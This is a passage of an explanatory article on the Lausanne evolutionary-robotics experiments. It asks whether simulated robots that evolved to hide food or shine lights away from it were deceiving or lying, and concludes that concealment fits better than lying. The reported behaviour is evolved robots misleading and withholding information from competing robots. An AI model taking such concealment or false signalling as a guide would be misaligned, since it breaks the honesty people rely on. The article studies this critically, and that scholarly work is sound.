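# Evolved false signals in robots: are they deception, and are they lies?

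## The robots and the claim that they lied

Between 2007 and 2011, Dario Floreano and Sara Mitri, engineers at the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, and Laurent Keller, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Lausanne, published a series of experiments on simulated robots. The robots searched an arena for "food" and could switch on a blue light visible to other robots. The researchers bred the robots' control programs over hundreds of generations, selecting those that kept a robot at the food longest, and wrote no rule for when the light should go on. When the robots competed as unrelated individuals, they evolved to use their lights in ways that hid the food's location or to shine them away from the food.

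In the Discover magazine article *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, Abrams (2008) described "cheater" robots that used their lights to pass off poison as food. The design of the experiments makes clear that the robots did not learn. Whether they lied is harder to settle, because it depends on what a lie requires and on whether a weaker word, such as deception or concealment, better describes the behaviour of a machine controlled by about thirty adjustable numbers.

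### How artificial evolution works

The method belongs to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers obtain a robot's control program by selection instead of writing it. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s. Each robot has a genome, which in the Lausanne work is a string of zeros and ones that determines how the robot responds to its sensors. The robots attempt a task, a computer scores them, and the next generation's genomes come from those of the best scorers.

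Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, started from 1,000 random genomes of 240 bits each and divided the robots into 100 groups of ten. After each group had gone through ten trials, the computer ranked all 1,000 robots by score and kept the top 200. To make a new robot, it drew two of these at random and, with a probability of 0.05, cut both genomes at a random point and exchanged the pieces (crossover). It kept one of the two resulting genomes, and each bit in that genome then had a 1 in 100 chance of mutating. Genomes therefore had 2.4 mutations on average, and about one in eleven had none. The next generation consisted of 1,000 new genomes, shuffled into new groups of ten.

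The cycle ran for 500 generations. A lucky early mutation might determine the outcome of a single run, so the researchers repeated the whole process 20 times from new random genomes. Each independent run is called a replicate.

The misleading lights appeared when the robots were unrelated and selected individually, as in the procedure just described. In other versions of the experiment, Floreano and colleagues filled each group with clones, or bred from all the robots in the best groups.

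At the start the genomes are random, and almost none of them produce useful behaviour. But among 1,000 genomes, a few happen to steer a robot towards red light or slow it down once it reaches food, and those few leave more descendants. After 500 generations, more than half the robots found the food within the first 30 seconds of a trial, even in control groups whose blue lights the researchers had disabled.

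Selection of this kind is more like stock breeding than natural selection. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, calls it "robot husbandry", because the experimenter decides in advance what counts as success. The Lausanne group gave the robots a light and a camera that could detect it, and chose how to score them and how large the food patch would be. They left open whether and how the robots would use the light.

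### The arena and the score

The arena measures 3 by 3 metres. The food and the poison stand near opposite corners, each 1 metre from its corner. Both are objects of 10 cm radius that glow red all the time, so they look the same to a robot's camera from a distance. A disc of grey paper, 25 cm in radius, lies under the food, and a black one lies under the poison. A robot has to drive onto the paper before the sensors on its underside can detect which object it has reached. "Food" and "poison" are therefore just convenient names for the two glowing objects, and "feeding" means spending time on a piece of paper.

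The robot is a small tracked vehicle, about 12 cm across. It has a 360-degree camera and a translucent ring that can light up blue. Every 50 milliseconds, its controller reads the sensors, sets the speed of the two tracks and turns the ring on or off. A trial lasts one minute, or 1,200 of these steps.

At each step a robot gains one point if it is on the grey paper and loses one if it is on the black. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, write the average score for a trial as

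P = (t_f − t_p − c·e) / 1200

where t_f is the number of steps at the food, t_p the number at the poison, e the number with the light on and c the cost of light per step. In most of the experiments c was zero. In one variant, which they added as a check, it was 0.04. So the score sometimes penalised light slightly and never rewarded it. A robot that shone at the food, at the poison, everywhere or nowhere earned exactly the same, unless its light changed where it or other robots went.

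The light did change where the robots went, and the food patch had room for only eight robots in groups of ten, or six in the groups of eight that Mitri, Floreano and Keller used later. Robots at the food sometimes pushed one another off the paper. At 20 steps a second, a robot that loses its place for three seconds misses 60 points. Turning on the light doesn't itself lose a robot points, but attracting others does, and a robot that stays dark while it feeds avoids that loss. Under individual selection, helping unrelated robots in the group doesn't benefit the helper, because the computer breeds from single robots and the neighbours carry no special share of the helper's genome.

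### The controller

A controller, which is a very small neural network, links the robot's sensors to its tracks. A neural network is a set of units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Each unit's output depends on the weighted sum of what it receives. The 2007 controller had ten input units and three output units. Two inputs registered food and poison. The other eight came from the camera. The software divided the camera's picture into four quarters and took one reading for red and one for blue in each. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third controlled the light.

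Each of the ten inputs fed directly into each of the three outputs, with no hidden layer of units between them in which readings could combine before they reached the tracks or the light. The network therefore had 30 weights. Eight bits of the genome encoded each weight as one of 256 values between −1 and 1, which accounts for the 240 bits.

For the light, the whole computation is one sum:

s = w_F·F + w_P·P + (four red readings, each times its weight) + (four blue readings, each times its weight)

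The light is on when s is above zero and off otherwise. (The network also passes s through a function, tanh, that squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. This matters for the speed of the tracks, but it never alters the sign, so the light is unaffected.)

A single negative weight can be enough to make a robot hide food. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot has a weight of 0.3 on red light ahead and −0.9 on food, and that the red reading is 0.5 and every other input is zero. Away from the food, the weighted sum is 0.15 and the robot's light is on. On the grey paper, the food input jumps to 1, the sum falls to −0.75 and the light goes out. If the food weight were positive instead, the light would stay on at the food.

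After a robot leaves the paper, its food and poison inputs shrink by 5% at every step, which gives the controller a short memory. In the invented case, if the red reading stayed the same, the light would stay off for a little under two seconds after the robot drove away.

From 2009 on, the published experiments used an eleventh input, a "bias" unit fixed at −1. It lets the genome specify some behaviour even when all the sensors read zero, where the robot would otherwise stand still in the dark. The extra input brings the total to 33 weights and 264 bits. Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), gives eleven inputs for the 2007 experiment too, and a crossover probability of 0.2 where the 2007 paper gives 0.05. Neither difference affects the argument here.

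### Evolved behaviour and learned behaviour

These robots could not learn in the ordinary sense of changing during their lives. Floreano and Keller describe the networks as having no synaptic plasticity, so the weights stayed fixed from a robot's first step to its last. Apart from the fading trace of food or poison, nothing inside the controller carried over from one moment to the next. A robot whose weights kept its light off at the food in the first trial would respond to the same readings in the same way in the tenth, however often other robots had pushed it off the paper in between.

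Genomes that kept a robot's light off at the food left more copies than genomes that did not, and after enough generations most robots had inherited one. This changed the make-up of the population without any single robot switching from revealing food to hiding it. "Robots evolved to hide food" is therefore a statement about a lineage, much like the statement that moths evolved to match tree bark.

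Popular Science (2009) reported that the robots had "learned to lie" and mistakenly said that the experimenters had programmed the first generation to light up on finding food, which makes it look as if later robots disobeyed by staying dark. The first genomes were in fact random. Consistent with this, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found that for the first three generations the chance that a robot would shine was indistinguishable from one half in every part of the arena.

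### Simulation and hardware

Press accounts also gave the impression that physical robots had evolved. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) described seven-inch-high robots that mated if they found food and died off if they didn't. Yong's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (2009) opened with ten robots moving around an arena in a Swiss laboratory, though it otherwise described the method accurately.

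Evolution ran in a physics-based simulator, a program that models the motion of the real robots, because using physical robots would have taken too long. One replicate takes 500 generations of 100 groups, each with ten one-minute trials, or 500,000 minutes. That is nearly a year of nonstop running in a single real arena, and the 2007 study had 80 replicates across its four combinations of relatedness and selection, not counting the controls. Floreano and colleagues loaded evolved genomes into physical robots afterwards, and they report that these robots behaved as the simulated ones had.

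The transfer from simulation to physical robots is a real test, because controllers evolved in software often fail on hardware when the simulator omits relevant physics, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Floreano and colleagues illustrated their success with a film and a photograph of robots shining blue around the food, but their statistics on misleading and suppressed lights come from simulated robots. This limits what the experiments can establish about physical machines in a messier room. It matters much less for the question of lying, because the simulated and physical robots use the same controller weights.

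### Signals and cues

Mitri, Floreano and Keller use a common biological definition, under which a signal is a behaviour, structure or chemical emission that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response has evolved too. Something can therefore inform an observer without being a signal. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* counts flower colour as a signal because it makes the flower conspicuous to pollinators, selection favoured it for doing so in many species, and pollinators use it to find their reward. The evolutionary conditions exclude brute force. A push makes another animal move, as *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* observes, but not through a response that evolved to be affected by pushes.

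A cue is something others can learn from although it did not evolve to inform them. In an example from the 2009 paper, an owl hears a small rodent rustling across the forest floor at night and learns where it is. The rodent gains nothing from making this noise and cannot avoid it entirely. Robots that flash blue light at random while they crowd around the food also produce a cue, since there is more blue light where there are more robots.

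Cues can turn into signals. Mitri's example is an injured bird, whose awkward movements show a predator that it is easy prey. If predators reliably attack such birds, healthy parents may evolve to fake injury and draw attackers away from their young. The faked injury misleads the predator, so it is natural to call it deceptive, but few people would call it a lie.

A signal is false if it misrepresents the facts, as when a blue light indicates food where there is none. Definitions of deception vary, and the test may be whether the sender benefits, why the behaviour evolved, or what the sender intends. Lying requires more, because on the traditional definition a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the hearer to believe it.

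## The 2007 experiment: lights that shone away from the food

The misleading lights evolved under one of four breeding regimes that Floreano and colleagues compared in 2007. The researchers wanted to know when robots would evolve to share information about food, even though sharing attracts competitors. They varied two conditions that, according to evolutionary theory, might favour sharing: whether the robots in a group were close relatives, and whether whole groups or single robots competed to reproduce.

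### Four ways of breeding the robots

Relatedness (r) was either 0 or 1. At r = 0, every robot had its own genome and joined one of the 100 groups, or colonies, at random. At r = 1, the computer made only 100 new genomes and copied each one ten times, so every colony consisted of ten clones.

Selection also took two forms. In individual selection, the 200 best robots became parents, whatever their colony. In colony selection, the parents were all 200 robots from the 20 colonies with the highest average scores.

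Combining the two gives four treatments. Floreano and colleagues ran 20 replicates of each, then 20 more of each with the blue lights disabled, for a total of 160 populations. The populations without lights show how well robots forage when they cannot signal.

In all four treatments, a robot that reveals the food can lose its place there to another robot. Among clones, the robot that takes the place has the same genome, so the loss doesn't reduce that genome's chance of being passed on. Among unrelated robots under colony selection, the newcomer has a different genome, but its points raise the colony average, which determines whether the first robot reproduces. Among unrelated robots under individual selection, the displaced robot gets neither benefit.

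Each treatment has to be compared with its own control to see what the lights did, because the four treatments produced foragers of different quality even without lights. *Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer 2007) gives approximate scores per trial: 200 points for clones under colony selection, 170 for clones under individual selection, 160 for unrelated robots under individual selection and 120 for unrelated robots under colony selection. The two middle treatments did not differ significantly. Floreano and colleagues attribute the variation to how efficiently each regime selects good foragers. For example, a colony of unrelated robots can probably reach the top 20 with several poor foragers in it, and those then breed along with the good ones.

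### Two honest codes

Floreano and colleagues summarised each population's behaviour with two numbers. The first, the signalling strategy, is the share of its time at the food that a robot spends with its light on, minus the same share at the poison. A value of 1 means that robots always shone at the food and never at the poison, and −1 means the reverse. For the second, they placed a robot 50 cm from a stationary robot whose blue light was on, and noted whether the first robot had moved closer or further away after ten time steps (half a second). They tested each robot four times. The average runs from −1, if every robot always retreated, to 1, if every robot always approached.

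Among clones under colony selection, robots in 12 of the 20 replicates came to shine mainly near the food. In the other eight, they shone near the poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling populations and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling ones. Across the 20 replicates, the rank correlation between the measures of signalling and response to light was 0.74.

Blue light indicated food in some populations and poison in others, although the robots, arena and scoring were identical. A light near the poison helps robots that avoid blue and harms those that approach it.

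The food code worked better, with a mean score of 259.6 points against 197.0 for the poison code. Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons. A robot at the food can signal for as long as it feeds, whereas a robot on the black paper loses a point for every step it stays to warn others. The blue rings also remain visible when a crowd of feeding robots hides the food's red glow. Mitri reports that clones under colony selection scored 14.1% more with lights than without. Most of that gain must have come from the food-signalling populations, because the poison-signalling average was no higher than the 200 or so points that Zimmer reports for the same treatment without lights.

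(The scale of these scores is uncertain. Mitri gives the two means as 0.43 and 0.33 of the maximum, which fits the published points only if a trial had 600 steps, although both the paper and the thesis state 1,200. Comparisons between treatments are unaffected.)

Lights also raised scores in the two mixed treatments, clones under individual selection and unrelated robots under colony selection, by 7.1% in one and 16.7% in the other. The same two codes appeared, and the response again tended to match the signal, with correlations of 0.81 for the clones and 0.60 for the unrelated robots. But the poison code was much weaker. At the poison, the clones had their lights on 18.3% of the time and the unrelated robots 24.0%, compared with 82.3% for clones under colony selection.

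### Why a population rarely changes its code

The eight poison-signalling populations of clones under colony selection would have scored higher with the food code, but none switched during the last 200 generations. Switching was difficult because the two halves of a code depend on different weights in the controller. The weights from the food and poison sensors to the light largely determine where a robot shines, while the weights from the blue camera readings to the tracks determine whether it approaches a light or turns away.

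If a mutation in a poison-signalling colony reverses only the signalling half of the code, the robots light up at the food, and their colony-mates, which still avoid blue, stay away from it. If a mutation reverses only the response half, the robots drive towards lights that mark the poison. In both cases the colony scores worse than its competitors, and selection removes the mutation before the other half can change. Floreano and colleagues describe the two codes as peaks separated by a valley of lower performance, an image biologists have used since the 1930s.

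The fitness valley between the two codes is shallower when robots use the code less. In the mixed treatments, robots seldom lit up at the poison, so a mutation disrupted less, and four populations switched from the poison code to the food code in the last 200 generations. Three of them consisted of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection.

Chance early in a run can therefore determine which code a population ends up with. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, found the same in 20 other populations of robots that foraged cooperatively. Two communication strategies emerged, depending on the order in which new traits happened to appear. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but the populations that used it did better when the researchers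 made all 20 compete with one another.

### Lights away from the food

In the fourth treatment, where unrelated robots were selected individually, robots in all 20 replicates tended to shine when far from the food. This alone would not make the lights misleading. The poison-signalling clones also shone away from the food, and other robots could benefit because they avoided blue light. If the unrelated robots had also evolved to avoid blue light, their lights would have helped others find the food.

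In 17 of the 20 replicates, however, the unrelated robots were attracted to blue light. This mismatch between where the lights shone and how other robots responded is the main evidence for calling the lights deceptive, and Floreano and colleagues found it surprising. If each population had been equally likely to be attracted or not, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about once in 400 experiments. This test counts every attracted population equally, however weak or strong the attraction. In the other three replicates, the robots showed no attraction on average, so lights away from the food would not have lured them.

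This was also the only treatment in which the lights made colonies worse off. Unrelated robots under individual selection scored 4.7% less with working lights than with disabled ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Zimmer's claim that the robots "ended up performing disastrously" overstates the loss. Based on Zimmer's own figure of about 160 points without lights, it was seven or eight points per trial, or less than a second of feeding time.

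If the robots had merely stopped giving one another useful information, we would expect them to score about as well as robots without lights. Their lower score suggests that responding to blue light harmed some of them. The colony average doesn't show which robots lost points, or whether they lost them by following a light away from the food. Zimmer describes robots as attracted to the lights even when this meant abandoning their food, but the attraction test recorded only how a robot moved when placed near one shining robot.

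There is also less evidence on where these robots shone than on the honest codes. The measure of signalling strategy compares signalling at the food with signalling at the poison and leaves out the other 95% of the floor. Floreano and colleagues cite an analysis of individual behaviour for their statement that robots shone far from the food, but they don't print the frequencies. Their two maps of light across the arena show a food-signalling colony and a poison-signalling colony, both made up of clones. The group first published frequencies for each part of the arena with its 2009 experiment.

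Later summaries describe this result differently. *Robots provide clues to evolution of communication*, a news item from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports deceptive signalling in "some" of the colonies of unrelated robots, although the tendency to shine far from the food appeared in every replicate. In *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) mention only the food and poison codes and report that robots with lights outperformed robots without them, which is true of three of the four treatments. Floreano and Keller, summarising the work in 2010, stress that unrelated robots under individual selection never evolved to share the food's location when doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

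### What the physical robots reproduced

Floreano and colleagues write that they transferred "the evolved genome" to physical robots, but they do not say which treatment it came from. Mitri repeats the sentence in the thesis, again referring to a single genome, and does not name a strategy or say how many physical trials or robots there were.

The published illustrations suggest that the physical robots used the food code. The photograph shows robots shining around the food, and Zimmer, in a passage about cooperating clones, describes the film as showing six robots finding a meal. The patch had room for eight, so the film would not have reproduced the crowding that makes revealing the food a disadvantage. A controller evolved among unrelated robots would presumably have run equally well on the same hardware, since it differs only in its weights. But neither the paper nor the thesis documents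 a physical robot luring another away from food.

### How the lights may have come to mislead

Floreano and colleagues offer a four-step explanation, which they call "potential", of why robots would approach a light that shines away from the food. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

At first the robots shine at random, which follows from their random genomes.

Next, selection produces robots that find the food and stay there, so they begin to crowd around it. The rising scores support this step directly.

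Crowding then makes blue light informative. Suppose seven of the ten robots are at the food and each robot has its light on half the time. On average, three or four lights are on at the food, and only one or two in the rest of the arena. A robot that drives towards blue tends to reach the food sooner, so selection favours attraction to blue light while the light is still only a cue. Floreano and colleagues tested this step in a separate experiment. They forced robots to shine at random, and the robots evolved to approach blue light. In 2007 they reported this result only as "data not shown", and the figures appeared two years later.

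The last step would turn the cue into a misleading signal. Once other robots approach blue light, a robot that shines away from the food can draw competitors off and reduce the crowding at the food. Floreano and colleagues write that such lights "would then have evolved as a deceptive strategy", and the conditional is appropriate because they did not measure this step. The explanation requires that attraction came before the change in lighting, but they published no record of the order. They also published no test of whether robots gained anything by shining far from the food. Selection might have favoured only darkness at the food, with the lights elsewhere left over from the original random flashing.

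They also report, in support, that attraction to blue light fell significantly during the last 200 generations. If the lights had become misleading, robots that followed them less would have scored better and left more descendants, so this explanation predicts a decline. But attraction would also have weakened if robots had simply stopped lighting up at the food, because blue light would then no longer have been a useful guide to it. The runs ended at generation 500, with robots in most populations still attracted, so the 2007 results don't show whether the attraction would eventually have disappeared.

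Mitri's 2009 thesis describes the experiment in nearly the same words but consistently leaves out the language of deception. Instead of a "deceptive signaling strategy", the phrase in the 2007 paper, Mitri describes a signalling strategy that lowered group performance, and writes that the lights away from the food evolved "to decrease competition near the food". By then Mitri, Floreano and Keller had run the random-light experiment again and measured how much a robot could learn from the lights it saw.

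## The 2009 experiment: hiding the food

In 2009, Mitri and colleagues examined two questions that the 2007 results had left open: how much information the blue lights provided about the food, and whether attraction to light evolved before the robots changed where they emitted it. They again used unrelated robots under individual selection, the treatment that had produced the misleading lights, and ran 20 replicates of each of two versions. In one version, every robot's light flashed at random. In the other, the genome controlled the light, as in 2007.

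### What random lights give away

In the random version, a robot's light had a 50% chance of being on at each time step, wherever the robot was. The genome controlled only the tracks, so no robot could use its light to reveal or hide anything. But from the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena, because the robots had begun to crowd there.

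The robots evolved to use this cue. After generation 9, they approached a shining robot significantly more often than they retreated from one, with an average response of 0.2 on the scale from −1 (retreat) to 1 (approach). These figures, which the 2007 paper left out, confirm that attraction to blue light can evolve while the light is still only a cue.

### The information index

Mitri and colleagues measured how much the blue light revealed about the food's location by analysing a searching robot's camera images. At every time step until the robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of the image from brightest to dimmest in blue light and noted the rank of the quarter containing the food. This gives four proportions, from p₁ (the share of steps with the food in the brightest quarter) to p₄ (the share with the food in the dimmest).

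If blue light is unrelated to the food's direction, each proportion is 0.25. If the food is always in the brightest quarter, p₁ is 1 and the other three are 0. To place other cases between these extremes, the index uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An outcome with probability p has a "surprise" of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by how often it occurs:

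H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Uncertainty is greatest when the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters, which gives H = ln 4, or about 1.386. The information index I is the fraction of this maximum that the pattern of blue light removes:

I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

Suppose the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. The brightest quarter contributes 0.52 × 0.654 = 0.340 to the entropy, and the other three contribute 3 × 0.16 × 1.833 = 0.880. The total is 1.220, so I = (1.386 − 1.220) / 1.386, or about 0.12. An index that looks low can still describe a useful cue, because the brightest quarter here contains the food about twice as often as it would by chance.

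Now suppose that the food is in the dimmest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. The same four numbers go into the sum, so I is again 0.12. The index measures how well the lights predict the food's direction, whether they point towards the food or away from it. If the competing robots had evolved lights that consistently pointed the wrong way, the index would have been high. A low index means that the lights give little information about where the food is.

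The index also includes time steps when the robot sees no blue light. If the software ranks equally dark quarters at random, these steps pull the index towards zero, so it can fall simply because there are fewer lights. For groups of eight clones, Mitri reports an average index of 0.16, compared with 0.36 on a version of the measure that leaves out the steps without light.

### When the light could evolve

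In the second version of the experiment, the robots again began by shining their lights about half the time, wherever they were. The information index rose as they started to crowd around the food and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. That peak was three quarters of the clones' figure, and the robots reached it before they had evolved any tendency to signal at the food. The index then dropped steeply until generation 46. In every generation after the 22nd, it was significantly lower than in the random-light experiment.

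The robots evolved to light up less often near the food, from 50% of the time at the start to about 12% in the last ten generations. After generation 52, they were significantly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison and, in all but one generation, than elsewhere in the arena.

Light also became rarer away from the food, though the decline there was smaller. Mitri and colleagues don't explain this decline, but two features of the controller could. First, the sum that determines whether the light is on includes the bias input and the readings of red light, which affect the light everywhere. A mutation that darkens a robot at the food through one of these inputs can therefore darken it elsewhere too. Second, the food input fades slowly, so a robot's light may stay off for a second or two after others push it off the paper, when it already counts as being away from the food.

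Attraction to blue light rose until generation 36, which was 20 generations after the information peak, and then declined until about generation 200. It averaged 0.06 from generation 36 to the end, less than a third of the level in the random-light experiment. Attraction was therefore rising before darkness at the food was well established, which is roughly the order that the 2007 explanation requires.

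### Why the food stayed visible

Not all the robots evolved to stay dark at the food. The information index never fell to zero, and the robots were still significantly attracted to blue light at generation 500. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. The less informative blue light is, the less a robot gains by approaching it. As attraction declines, a robot that shines at the food draws fewer competitors, so shining is less of a disadvantage.

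The loss from shining at the food can become small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a robot that shines there loses three seconds of feeding, or 60 points, in one trial out of ten, which averages six points per trial. If attraction falls to a third of its former level, and the loss falls with it, the robot loses only two points per trial. Robots start each trial at random positions and differ in how quickly they find the food, so two points will seldom determine whether a robot is among the 200 that reproduce.

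Mutation keeps producing robots that shine at the food. It alters the weight from the food sensor to the light in about 8% of new genomes. Most of these changes probably make little difference, but some turn a dark robot into one that shines. Once selection is weak enough, mutation adds shining robots about as fast as selection removes them.

To test this explanation, the researchers estimated how strongly selection acted against shining at the food in each generation, using the correlation between shining there and scoring poorly across the 1,000 robots. Selection against shining tended to be stronger when the robots were more attracted to blue light, which fits the explanation. But the association was weak, with an average correlation of 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 replicates. Noise may account for some of the weakness, since each estimate depends on a single generation's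 scores.

Lighting up less often also does little to hide a crowd. Suppose eight robots are at the food with their lights on 12% of the time, and the other two are away from both food and poison with their lights on half the time. Of these figures, only the 12% was measured. On average, each place has about one light on (8 × 0.12 = 0.96 and 2 × 0.5 = 1). But the paper around the food covers 2.4% of the floor, while the area away from both food and poison covers 95.3%, so the light at the food is about 38 times as intense per unit of floor.

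If the eight robots at the food had also kept their lights on half the time, the ratio would have been about 159. Dimming removes three quarters of the contrast, but the rest is still conspicuous. The eight would have to keep their lights off about 99.7% of the time to make the food no brighter than the rest of the floor. From where one of the two remaining searchers is, at least one light is on at the food 64% of the time, always in the same direction. The other searcher's light is on half the time and may be in any direction.

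### Fewer mutations, but no less information

If mutation maintains the light at the food, a lower mutation rate should reduce that light. In an additional experiment, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation and crossover rates to a hundredth of their normal values from generation 250 onwards. This lowered the mutation rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 per bit, although the 2009 article misprints both figures as ten times higher. They kept the normal rates until generation 250 because populations with so few mutations lacked the diversity to evolve good foraging.

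Robots in these populations had their lights on 8% of the time near the food, compared with 12% at the normal rates. But neither the information index nor the attraction to blue light differed significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and were more concentrated at the food, which made up for their lights being on less often.

The experiment suggests that mutation is responsible for part of the remaining light. But if shining at the food reduced fitness by a constant amount, standard population genetics would predict that the share of robots doing it would settle at a level roughly proportional to the mutation rate, so cutting that rate a hundredfold should have eliminated nearly all the light. Attraction to blue light stayed the same, so it is hard to argue that shining had become much less harmful. Perhaps 250 generations were too few for the populations to settle,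 or selection was already so weak that chance mattered more.

The standard deviation was 0.24, three times the mean of 0.08, so most values must have been close to zero and a few very high. Most of the remaining light therefore came from a small minority, either of robots or of whole populations, that lit up at the food most of the time.

### Differences between robots

Robots also differed widely at the normal mutation rate. Mitri and colleagues found that, of all 200,000 robots in the last ten generations of the 20 replicates, 61.5% never shone near the food and 11.2% shone there more than half the time, so an average of 12% or 13% describes few individual robots. "The robots evolved to hide the food" is true of the majority and of the trend, but many robots in the final generations still revealed it.

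Responses to blue light also varied. About a third of the robots (32.6%) retreated from it more often than they approached, and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot. Yong describes the second group as "strongly drawn" to the light. But the average attraction score was only 0.05, so a robot could qualify if its approaches outnumbered its retreats by just over ten in 100 tests.

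The robots' responses to the light varied more within populations when the light could evolve than when it was random. This is expected under weak selection, since following the light mattered less when it could evolve. The researchers suggest that the same process may help explain why some animals vary so much in traits that hide them, such as the camouflage colours of moths.

### The same treatment, described differently

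Apart from small details of the controller and the crossover rate, the 2009 experiment with evolving lights repeated the 2007 treatment that Floreano and colleagues had called deceptive. In 2009, however, the researchers wrote that the robots concealed or suppressed information, and Mitri states in the thesis that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other".

The measurements support the later description. If selection had favoured lights that drew competitors away, as in the 2007 explanation, we would expect light away from the food to rise above the 50% produced by random genomes, or at least to stay at that level. Instead it declined, and the robots shone even less at the food.

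This doesn't rule out luring. The "elsewhere" category covers 95.3% of the floor, and an average over that much area could hide a few places where lights drew robots away. The researchers also estimated selection only on light at the food, so they would have missed a weak benefit from shining elsewhere. Mitri concludes that deception is not the only outcome to expect when interests conflict, but the same chapter still describes selection for robots to shine in other areas "instead". The 2009 frequencies don't directly support that last claim.

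Working lights lowered the unrelated robots' performance by 4.7% in 2007, and concealment alone does not explain this loss. Mitri attributes it to a few robots that responded to blue light in extreme ways. For 97.7% of the robots, the response was between −0.29 and 0.37, and differences within this range did not significantly affect performance. The best average was 0.29 of the maximum score, at a response of 0.09. The remaining 2.3% of the robots averaged only 0.01 of the maximum score.

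These robots can account for only part of the loss. If 2.3% of a population scores 0.01 instead of 0.29, the population average falls by about 0.006, or 2.2%, which is less than half of the 4.7% loss. The group also included both robots that strongly approached blue light and robots that strongly avoided it. Some may have lost points by following lights away from the food, but others did badly because they fled from lights, including any at the food.

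### Is hiding the food a form of deception?

The evidence for concealment is good. Robots that stayed dark at the food gave other robots less information, and selection favoured this because it kept competitors away. Researchers disagree about whether such concealment is also deception.

In *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), the biologists Searcy and Nowicki doubt that withholding a signal should count as deception. They imagine an animal that calls only when it finds more food than it can eat. Other animals would benefit from hearing about smaller finds too, but a call still reliably indicates a large one, and the caller has not broken its own convention. Searcy and Nowicki also see little use for the idea of deception by withholding where there is no expectation of cooperation, as in fights. There is no such expectation among the unrelated robots either.

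Searcy and Nowicki contrast their view with that of the biologist Marc Hauser, who counts silence as deceptive if the animal benefits from it and would typically signal in that situation. The dark robots meet the first condition, but it is doubtful that they meet the second. The 2009 results include no stage at which robots shone more at the food than elsewhere, so there was no established food signal to withhold. Hauser's test would apply better to the 2007 populations that used the food code, where a robot feeding in the dark would have broken a pattern to which others had adapted.

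The philosophers Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, distinguish deceiving someone from keeping them in the dark. They hold that deception must leave the receiver's probabilities less accurate than before. In their shell game example, a ball is under one of three cups, and you turn over a cup that is empty. You still don't know where the ball is, and the probability of each remaining cup, including the wrong one, has risen from a third to a half. But you have ruled out a false possibility, so nobody has misled you. Other researchers, including Fallis in earlier work, count merely preventing someone from becoming better informed as deception.

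Withholding information can mislead, as Fallis and Lewis acknowledge, and the invented crowd of eight is an example. If each robot shines 12% of the time, all eight are dark 36% of the time. For an observer who knows this and thinks each quarter of the view is equally likely to contain the food, seeing no light in one quarter lowers the probability that the food is there from 25% to about 11%. If the food is there, the darkness has made the observer's estimate less accurate.

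The robots' controllers don't make this inference. A blue reading of zero adds nothing to the sums that set the speed of the tracks, so a dark quarter neither attracts nor repels a robot. The robot still steers by the red light and by any blue light from other directions. Darkness at the food gives the robot no help in finding it, which leaves the robot closer to ignorant than mistaken.

A definition by the philosophers Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, comes closer to including the robots. It requires that the deceptive trait have the function of either misinforming another individual or causing it to miss a particular piece of information. They include the second possibility to cover animals that withhold information, and darkness at the food fits it well, because selection favoured dark robots when others failed to find the food. But the definition also requires that the trait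 actually lead to misinformation, and a robot that merely remains uninformed hasn't been misinformed. Artiga and Paternotte mention that silence can itself count as a signal, so darkness might meet this requirement if the observer can draw conclusions from it.

Concealment at the food can still make the lights elsewhere misleading, even if the robots elsewhere shine no more than before. In the earlier example, eight robots are at the food and two are elsewhere. If all ten shine half the time, four out of five lights are at the food. If the eight cut their shining to 12% of the time and the other two don't change, only about half the lights are at the food. A searcher that approaches a random light will then go to the wrong place about half the time instead of one time in five.

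## When false signals evolve and when honest ones do

The misleading and hidden lights evolved among unrelated robots, while groups of clones evolved honest codes. Relatedness in many animal groups falls between these extremes. Mitri and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, published online in 2010 and in print in 2011, to find out how the blue light's reliability changes as relatedness rises.

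### Five levels of relatedness

Each population had 100 groups of eight robots. The researchers defined relatedness as the probability that a robot seeing a light is a clone of the robot emitting it. At every level of relatedness, the computer bred from the best 160 of the 800 robots, regardless of their group, so there was no colony selection.

Besides the two extremes, 0 and 1, they created three intermediate levels by mixing clones of different genomes. At the lowest, a group contained three robots with one genome, three with another and two with a third. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to pick a signaller and a receiver from eight robots. The two are clones in 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 of them, so r = 14/56 = 0.25. Six clones and two unrelated robots give 0.54, and seven clones and one unrelated robot give 0.75. With 30 replicates at each of the five levels, there were 150 populations.

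The researchers measured reliability with the version of the information index that excludes time steps when a robot saw no blue light.

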